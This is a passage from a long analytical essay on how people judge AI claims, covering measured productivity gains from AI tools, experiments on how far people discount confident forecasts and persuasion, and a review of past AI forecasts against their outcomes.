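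### Measurements since the slowdown

The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a larger trial that August, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) judged that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but that the new data were too unreliable to show by how much. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the true figure could lie between 38% less and 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

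The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off.

Suppose AI saves a programmer 60% of the time on a third of their tasks and 10% on the rest, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is about 27%. If the programmer leaves the tasks with the 60% saving out of the trial, the researchers will measure only 10%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. But people may also prefer AI because it makes work less tiring, so their reluctance to work without it is only indirect evidence that it saves time.

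Researchers have since measured several different things:

- *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which AI saved 20% of the time on design tasks, among participants who finished them.
- Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI made programmers more productive, but that firms' output of software rose by less. With AI agents, which carry out longer tasks by themselves, colleagues needed more time to review the code and more often sent it back.
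- METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two of Anthropic's models. People working with the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups used AI, so this pilot study measures the gain from a better model, not the gain over working without one.

Chen and Stratton's result also shows why a programmer's accurate impression can mislead an employer. If AI halves the time one person spends writing code but doubles the time a colleague spends checking it, the first person will sincerely report saving a lot of time.

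Evidence from inside AI companies is harder for outsiders to check. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers must rely partly on METR's judgement.

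### Simple tasks

People also overestimate how much time AI saves on small everyday tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people, using tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. In the second study, some people predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them either alone or with GPT-4o.

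| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but thought that AI would take half as long as it did. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower, mostly because writing a prompt takes time. For a sum like 27 plus 56, typing the question takes longer than working out the answer.

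Brief experience of using AI made the misjudgement worse. In the third study, people who had just done two tasks with AI were less inclined to agree that the easy tasks that followed were quicker without it. They chose AI for 44.5% of those easy tasks, compared with 27.7% among people who had done the first two without AI.

However, choosing AI for a simple task isn't always a mistake, because someone may reasonably accept a slower method that feels easier. In the second study, using AI reduced the mental effort people reported, though by less than others had predicted. The experiment also required the AI group to use the chatbot for every task, even trivial ones. It shows that people misjudge AI's speed on tasks lasting a minute or two, but it didn't test how well they judge a tool that does a day's work.

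### What testimonials and personal trials can establish

The sham-AI experiments showed that a satisfied user's testimonial is weak evidence of how much a tool helped. Users can misjudge the quality of their work as well as its speed. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes experiments in which about 500 people worked on reasoning problems from a law-school admissions test. Those who used AI overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers had promised them extra pay for judging their performance accurately.

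Testimonials may also describe how much faster people work with a tool, when a buyer wants to know how much more valuable their work becomes. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much AI had increased each. The median answer was three times for speed and, depending on the wording of the question, between 1.4 and 2 times for value. A researcher may build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the project hardly needed a dashboard, the tool has saved much less than a week of useful work.

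Seven people in the survey gave at least two answers saying that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. They may have corrected for a real bias or overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from random.

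A personal trial gives better evidence about whether a tool can do a job. One success disproves "AI can't do this", provided that nobody secretly helped, and one failure disproves "it never makes mistakes". Measuring reliability takes more tests. Software that reads only 60% of contracts correctly will get five out of five right about 8% of the time, and software that reads 95% correctly will make at least one mistake in five contracts about 23% of the time. The test material also has to resemble the material the firm will use the software on, as the Workado case showed.

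Time savings are harder for one person to measure because tasks vary so much. Suppose a programmer's tasks take two hours on average, with a standard deviation of two hours, and she times ten with AI and ten without. Chance alone will typically make the two averages differ by around 50 minutes, so she could easily miss a real saving of 20%, which is 24 minutes. She also needs to flip a coin to choose which tasks to do with AI. If she uses it only on tasks that suit it, she will learn how well it does on those, but not how much time it would save on the rest.

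Even a careful trial tests only one version of a tool. A lawyer who found in 2023 that a chatbot invented cases was right about that version, but she would need to repeat the test before judging the current one. A satisfied customer would also need to test a tool again if its supplier had since switched to a cheaper model.

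## How far do people already discount confident claims?

Some psychologists think people are fairly good at working out whom to believe, although experiments on confidence, repetition and irrelevant detail can make listeners look gullible. Many people who hear predictions about AI change their minds only slightly. But a listener may ignore a claim because she has correctly judged it to be weak or because she is stubborn, and it is hard to tell which from a survey.

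### The case against gullibility

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They reason that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to influence them and do best to say whatever achieves that, true or false. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Yet people talk to each other all the time, so they must judge speakers well enough to benefit from listening on average.

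Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd. We trust strangers not to knock us over, but we also watch where they are going, and we watch more closely if somebody starts to stagger.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people accept what they hear automatically and reject it only afterwards, if at all. In one of his experiments, participants read statements about words in Hopi, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. As his theory predicted, people distracted during the signal later remembered false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that learning that a monishna isn't a star has no consequences for anybody, so participants had no reason to make an effort. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments with statements that would matter more if false,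 such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find automatic acceptance.

If this is right, people should be least careful with claims that make no difference to them. Someone who hears on the radio that AI will run most factories by 2040 may not question it, because they have nothing to decide, while a law firm about to pay for software has a reason to look harder. The evolutionary argument also requires only that listening benefits people on average, which is possible even if they are often wrong about one subject. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, attributes much of speakers' honesty to their listeners' vigilance. That pressure to be honest is presumably weaker when listeners can't catch a mistake for fifteen years.

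Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, goes further. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews evidence from experimental psychology against the old idea that people defer too easily. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him about his book *Not Born Yesterday*, summarizes his view as being that mass persuasion by politicians, religious leaders or advertisers almost never changes public opinion much, and that people are too hard to influence rather than too easy.

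Advertising seems to be a counterexample, since companies would hardly pay for it if it did nothing. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* answers that many brands of toothpaste or soda are almost identical, so a shopper loses nothing by following an appealing advertisement, and the company can profit without persuading anyone of anything false. But the reviewer adds that deceivers can exploit this habit of responding to small cues. The answer also works less well for AI products, which can differ a great deal, so a magazine that picks the wrong AI-text detector may falsely accuse its own writers of using AI.

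*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposed that consumers also learn about sales tactics over their lives and use this knowledge to interpret what sellers tell them. A shopper who has often seen "only two left at this price" may take it as a tactic rather than a fact about the stock. The model doesn't imply that people always cope well with persuasion. Knowing how car dealers talk, for example, does little to help someone notice that a company measured its detector's accuracy on the wrong kind of text.

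### Telling people when AI will take their jobs

Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how Americans react to predicted arrival dates for "transformative AI", in an experiment summarized in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They surveyed 2,440 adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts predicted AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Each group saw a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group saw no date.

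Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, said how sure they were, and rated how much they worried about losing work. They also gave their opinions on policies such as job retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

Earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about job loss or more supportive of the policies. Taken together, the three groups that saw a date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy views were about the same. Their estimates of when automation would come also hardly changed, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about the risks of automation "stubborn".

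Taken separately, only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss. Yet a threat two years away should worry people more than one 36 years away if they believe both equally. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible, but their experiment didn't test that.

Their suggestion makes sense even if readers trusted the experts equally in each case. Suppose a reader starts out giving transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 40% chance by 2060, and that an expert prediction triples the odds of whichever date she reads. Her belief in the first goes from 2% to about 6%, and in the second from 40% to 67%. The same trust produces a much bigger change for the later date. (These figures are invented.)

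Chance is another possible explanation. If, for example, worry rose by 0.14 points in the 2060 group and 0.10 in the 2026 group, each with a standard error of 0.06, only the first increase would be statistically significant by the usual test. But the 0.04-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which deals with how distance in time affects people's judgements. A replication by many laboratories, published in April 2026, found only limited support for that theory, so the case for expecting an early date to alarm people may have been weaker than it seemed. Menon and Zhang's experiment varied the date but not how sure the experts sounded, so it shows that a forecast can have little effect but doesn't show how much people discount confidence.

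### Longer arguments about jobs

Political statements moved opinion somewhat more. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician who promised new jobs, warned of job losses or did both. The table compares their answers with those of people who read no statement.

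| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic version raised this to about 71%. The larger changes in the last column may partly reflect memory, because people wrote down their reasons soon after reading a text that gave them some. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. It is hard to explain this by saying that people believed what they read. Perhaps any statement about AI made them feel that somebody should do something.

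The statements had more effect on people whose earlier beliefs they contradicted. If people are as hard to influence as Mercier argues, they might have been expected to resist these statements. However, people who already agreed with a statement could not shift as far towards it.

People can also agree with a statement without acting on it. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% did. A more extreme case is the rumour, retold in Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, that a Washington pizzeria hid a child sex ring. Millions of believers spread it, and one man stormed the restaurant with a rifle. If the rest had been certain it was true, more of them would presumably have done something. People who tell a pollster that AI will take most jobs may also hold that belief too weakly to act on it.

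People can also hold firm expectations about AI without knowing much about it. In the group that read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But when given three options for how language models work, only 24% chose the correct one, prediction, which is worse than random guessing. Such people may resist a forecast without good reason.

More specific information can change expectations. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), German tax firms revised their beliefs after receiving information about how far technology could automate particular occupations. They also revised their beliefs about occupations the information didn't cover. A tax firm has to plan its hiring, so it has more reason to take the information seriously than someone answering a general survey.

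Policy opinions are a poor measure of whether people believed a forecast. A person can accept that AI will take many jobs and still think a basic income is a bad idea. People can also become more supportive of social policy without feeling more at risk. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age British adults use generative AI. Those who used it felt at no greater risk than the others and liked the technology more, yet they were more supportive of progressive social policy.

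### Arguments that AI is dangerous

Headlines about human extinction have a modest effect on what people believe about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read five headlines, with short introductions, about catastrophic risks from AI thought AI more capable of causing such a catastrophe than people who saw no headlines. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale it was 0.31, which was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run.

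Even then, people considered immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses more likely than catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from these harms, and found no consistent sign that it does.

Longer texts changed some opinions but not others. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 people read excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers, such as doctors and teachers, didn't change. This comparison had no control group, and excerpts about catastrophe may have given people little reason to reconsider that question.

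The main part of the experiment compared humanlike descriptions of AI ("how they think") with plain ones ("the mechanisms behind them"). The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. That supports Mercier on one point, since people responded more to what a text claimed than to how it was phrased. But a single session can't show what years of humanlike descriptions might do.

Views changed even less in an informal poll. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one short argument, and estimated it again. In the main round, 65% gave the same answer, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

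People weren't especially good at telling strong arguments from weak ones, however. The pollsters included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People found it one of the three most compelling arguments, but it was also one of the three that raised their estimates least. In an earlier round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

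An appeal to expert opinion raised estimates the least. The argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, and the median participant had started at 11%. As a reader of the post suggested, people may have moved towards the experts' number, which for many meant lowering their estimate. The result therefore may not reflect distrust of experts.

A live event persuaded more of its audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

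About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of them didn't change their answer.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
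| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One person had heard nothing about the subject before. Newcomers changed most, but this doesn't show that they were gullible, because people have more to learn from an argument the first time they hear it than the tenth. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. That increase is harder to defend after an hour with one main speaker.

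The respondents had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their estimates started far above the 5% median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. There was no comparison group, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even anonymously. Soares also co-wrote both the book and the study. The event shows that a sympathetic audience can move further, but it is little evidence of how the public would respond.

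### Do people allow for a speaker's interests?

People who know that a speaker gains from being believed should discount the claim, but they may not know by how much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Telling people that their adviser gained from high estimates made them discount the advice, but it also led the advisers to exaggerate more, and the discount was too small to make up for this.

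For example, suppose the jar holds $18, and an adviser whose conflict is secret says $20. Once he has to disclose it, he says $24, perhaps because he expects a discount or feels that fair warning excuses him. A listener who knocks off $3 ends up at $21, further from the truth than if she had believed the first figure completely. (These amounts are invented.)

The same researchers found a similar pattern in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). But *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that disclosure could help when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest, because many then chose to avoid it. The head of an AI company can't avoid the conflict without leaving the company. Listeners already know that he benefits from optimism about AI, but it is hard for them to work out how much to discount his claims.

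Experiments with persuasive chatbots have had mixed results on whether a warning makes people more careful. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their opinions, and in the second study some also learned about its specific motives. The warning gave some protection. In *Just the Facts* (2026), where a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, telling people that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The warned participants' belief in the conspiracy still fell by 9.1 points, or about half a standard deviation.

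Evidence did make a difference in the conspiracy experiment. The chatbot was much less persuasive when the researchers told it to persuade without facts or reasoned counterarguments. When they let it present relevant facts but didn't tell it to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points. People who ignored the warning about its aims may therefore have been sensible, since a fact is equally good evidence whether or not the speaker is trying to persuade. A warning doesn't improve people's judgement if it makes them resist true and false claims alike.

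Polls suggest the public is already wary of AI companies. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports a survey by the AI company Anthropic in which 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. The question was about who should have power over AI rather than whether companies tell the truth. Someone who doesn't want a company to set the rules for AI might still believe the accuracy figure on its website.

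People who are generally distrustful may also believe a particular claim. A buyer could tell a pollster that AI companies exaggerate, then choose a detector because its maker advertises 98% accuracy. Similarly, some people in the weight-guessing experiments followed a confident adviser even though they rated that adviser cautiously.

### Following advice on weights but not on jobs

People followed an adviser most of the way on a stranger's weight, and hardly moved when experts gave them a date for AI. Both reactions can be reasonable, because people know different amounts to begin with. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight of advice is:

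weight of advice = own uncertainty² / (own uncertainty² + adviser's uncertainty²)

Uncertainty here is the typical size of an error, measured as a standard deviation. Suppose someone guessing a weight from a photograph is typically off by 30 pounds and believes the adviser is typically off by 10. She should give the advice a weight of 30² / (30² + 10²) = 0.90, close to the 0.93 that people without feedback gave the confident adviser.

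Now suppose she expects AI to take over her job in 2055, give or take 5 years, and reads an expert forecast of 2030 that she thinks could easily be 15 years out. The right weight on the forecast is 25 / (25 + 225) = 0.10, so she should move her estimate 2.5 years earlier. She is using the same rule in both cases, so it would be wrong to call her gullible in the first or closed-minded in the second.

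Many vendors' claims are more like the photographs. Few people have an opinion about how often a particular program misses a risky clause in a contract, though most have one about whether machines will take their jobs. A salesman's claim can sway people a lot when they have no estimate of their own. Public resistance to AI forecasts therefore gives little reassurance about AI washing.

The calculation also shows how refusing to update can be a mistake. The woman who expected 2055 gave herself a margin of 5 years, but hardly anyone can predict such a thing that precisely. If a margin of 20 years is more realistic, the right weight becomes 400 / (400 + 225) = 0.64, and she should move 16 years, to 2039. She may think she is being properly sceptical of an overconfident expert when her own estimate is too precise. An enthusiast makes the same mistake if she is sure that AI will take over her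 job in 2028 and dismisses a well-supported forecast of 2045.

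## Have people overestimated or underestimated AI progress?

People who barely react to bold AI forecasts are making a mistake only if those forecasts deserve more weight. One way to check is to look at forecasts whose dates have passed. Careful forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on tests, but several famous predictions about what AI would do in the world did not come true on time.

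### What forecasters expected in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI and climate change or superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 were known when the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summed up the results.

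Four of the outcomes concerned tests of AI. Three were scores on benchmarks, standard sets of problems researchers use to compare AI systems. These benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth outcome was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. The table shows how likely people had thought each outcome was.

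| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 2.3% chance still happens about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't show that the superforecasters were too sure. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but better language models helped to cause all of them, so the outcomes weren't independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply about one chance in 32,000 of getting all four, but if the outcomes always rose or fell together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%.

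The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

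Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The superforecasters may have done so badly on AI because they were used to expecting little change. That habit is good for someone who mostly forecasts wars and treaties, and it would have worked well on much of this tournament.

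Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had already seen forecasters make the same error. In his 2021 contest, they expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The true results fell in "the far right tail" of what people had predicted, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still expected too little. (The two reviews disagree about who did worst overall. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* names the superforecasters, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* names the experts.)

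### A panel that forecasts every month

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people for new forecasts every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

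In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, two more than earlier models had solved between them. The jump was therefore less dramatic than it looks in percentages, but GPT-5.2 still reached the experts' 2030 score about five years early.

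The panel's survey of April and May 2026 asked about a measure from METR, which tests AI systems on software tasks and records how long each task takes a human expert. The longest tasks that a system completes 80% of the time give its "time horizon". When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these median forecasts:

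| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year it reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts'.

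The record would reach eight hours in less than one and a half more doublings. It had just doubled, yet the public's median date for eight hours was 2037, eleven years away. People may have had little idea what the measure meant, so their answer could reflect a vague sense that such things take a long time. The superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts did, whereas in 2022 they had expected slower progress. They may have learned from their earlier misses.

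### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, made with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports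 that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so "substantially assist" seems a fair description.

This doesn't show that 60% was too low. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance over fifteen years thinks it more likely than not, but hasn't said when it will happen. If she thought the chance of a first success was the same each year, it would be about 6% a year. A proof in the first full year would then have surprised her, but events with a 6% chance do sometimes happen.

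The proof is some evidence about which of the disagreeing experts to trust. If a listener had equally trusted an expert who gave the proof an 81% chance and one who gave it 30%, she should now favour the more optimistic one by 2.7 to 1 (0.81/0.30). That is a moderate shift, and one outcome can't justify much more.

### What did the 23% mean?

One of the panel's questions seemed to give the broader answer that many readers wanted. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and the rapid scenario was the closest to what the heads of AI companies were predicting. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

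But the blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match. A share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if it isn't. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, she should predict a vote share of 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). If she predicts 23% instead, she must think the chance of rapid progress is only about 4%. The same answer could therefore come from people with very different expectations. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and others probably did too.

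The researchers corrected the report's wording but defended the question. They argued that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but votes can be counted, so the panel's answers can be scored. They also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, because each rests on several kinds of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but thought the researchers should also have asked the panel directly how likely rapid progress was. Because they did not, the 23% should not be quoted as the experts' probability of rapid progress.

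### Predictions and denials by named people

Public figures rarely give probabilities, but some of their claims have a deadline and an outcome.

| Who | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | It is "completely obvious" that deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021 | US hospitals and clinics still needed more radiologists |
| Elon Musk | AI will be smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
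| Eliezer Yudkowsky | An AI will win Olympiad gold | 2025 | Came true in July 2025 |
| Bryan Caplan, 2023 | No AI will get A's on five of six of his exams | January 2029 | GPT-4 got an A on the one it tried, within three months |
| Robert de Neufville, 2025 | The best language models "still can't compete" with the best human forecasters | None | AI agents nearly level by August 2026 |

The first three come from the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions. By September it had settled five of the eleven it lists, four of them as misses. Since it collects the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, one success in five isn't a base rate for AI forecasts in general.

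Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people "should stop training radiologists now" and that software would obviously do better. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, and a shortage persists, which makes his advice look bad. These figures don't settle whether he was right about the software, because hospitals can go on hiring radiologists long after a program matches them at reading scans. The AI Forecast Ledger graded the prediction by whether AI had displaced radiologists, which is a different and harder test.

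Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, made the Olympiad prediction in a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano. He won when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. Betting on an event shows that someone thinks it more likely than the odds imply, but they may still think it quite unlikely. So Yudkowsky deserves credit for judging the chance better than Christiano, but the bet doesn't show that he was sure.

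Caplan, an economist, gave ChatGPT his labour economics midterm and marked it a D. In *AI Bet*, he put the base rate for new technologies "grossly overpromising and underdelivering" at 95% or more, wrote that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria, and backed his view with a six-year bet. Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A that would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. The bet was about five exams, so one A was not enough to win it, but Caplan himself reported the result, with "surprise and no small dismay", in Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*.

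His base rate may have misled him because it was about the wrong thing. If 95% of new technologies fall short of what their promoters say, that is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy on schedule. It is much weaker evidence about whether a program that already gets a D will get an A within six years. A better comparison for that is how quickly earlier programs improved on exams.

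De Neufville, a professional forecaster, thinks his claim about what AI couldn't do in 2025 was probably true when he made it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he explains that he had also suspected language models might be the wrong tool for the job, but no longer does. When he wrote that, a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. His claim had gone out of date in about a year. He hadn't said the limit was permanent, and readers who assumed it was would have been wrong.

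Vague claims are harder to place in such a table. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the AI Forecast Ledger marks this prediction as missed. But Lifland and Kokotajlo had forecast that coding AIs would "function more like employees" that year, and in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) they judged their forecast fairly accurate. Both verdicts could be honest, because nobody had said what an AI must do to count as an employee.

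### Too early or simply wrong?

A failed prediction can be wrong about what will happen or only about when it will happen. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year for the following twelve months and grades them in its next edition. It has graded 69 predictions since 2018, with 33 counted as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses.

According to the State of AI Report's editors, its failed predictions were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. That didn't happen within the year, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which was also too early.

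Other misses were about direction. The editors expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off, and it didn't. That was a sceptical prediction, and they call it their worst recent miss. With half credit for partial hits, they scored 75% on what the industry would do and 63% on research, but only 38% on investment and on geopolitics. (Those figures cover the predictions made up to 2024.)

The record has two weaknesses as evidence. The editors grade their own predictions, though they publish a reason for each verdict. They also give no probabilities, so we can't tell from their 48% hit rate whether they were overconfident. They would have been perfectly calibrated if they had privately given each prediction a 48% chance.

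If every miss counted as "just early", no forecast could fail, since almost anything might happen eventually. Listeners also often need to know when a change will happen. A medical student who gave up radiology in 2016 because of Hinton's prediction lost at least ten years of work in a field with a shortage, even if software does replace radiologists one day.

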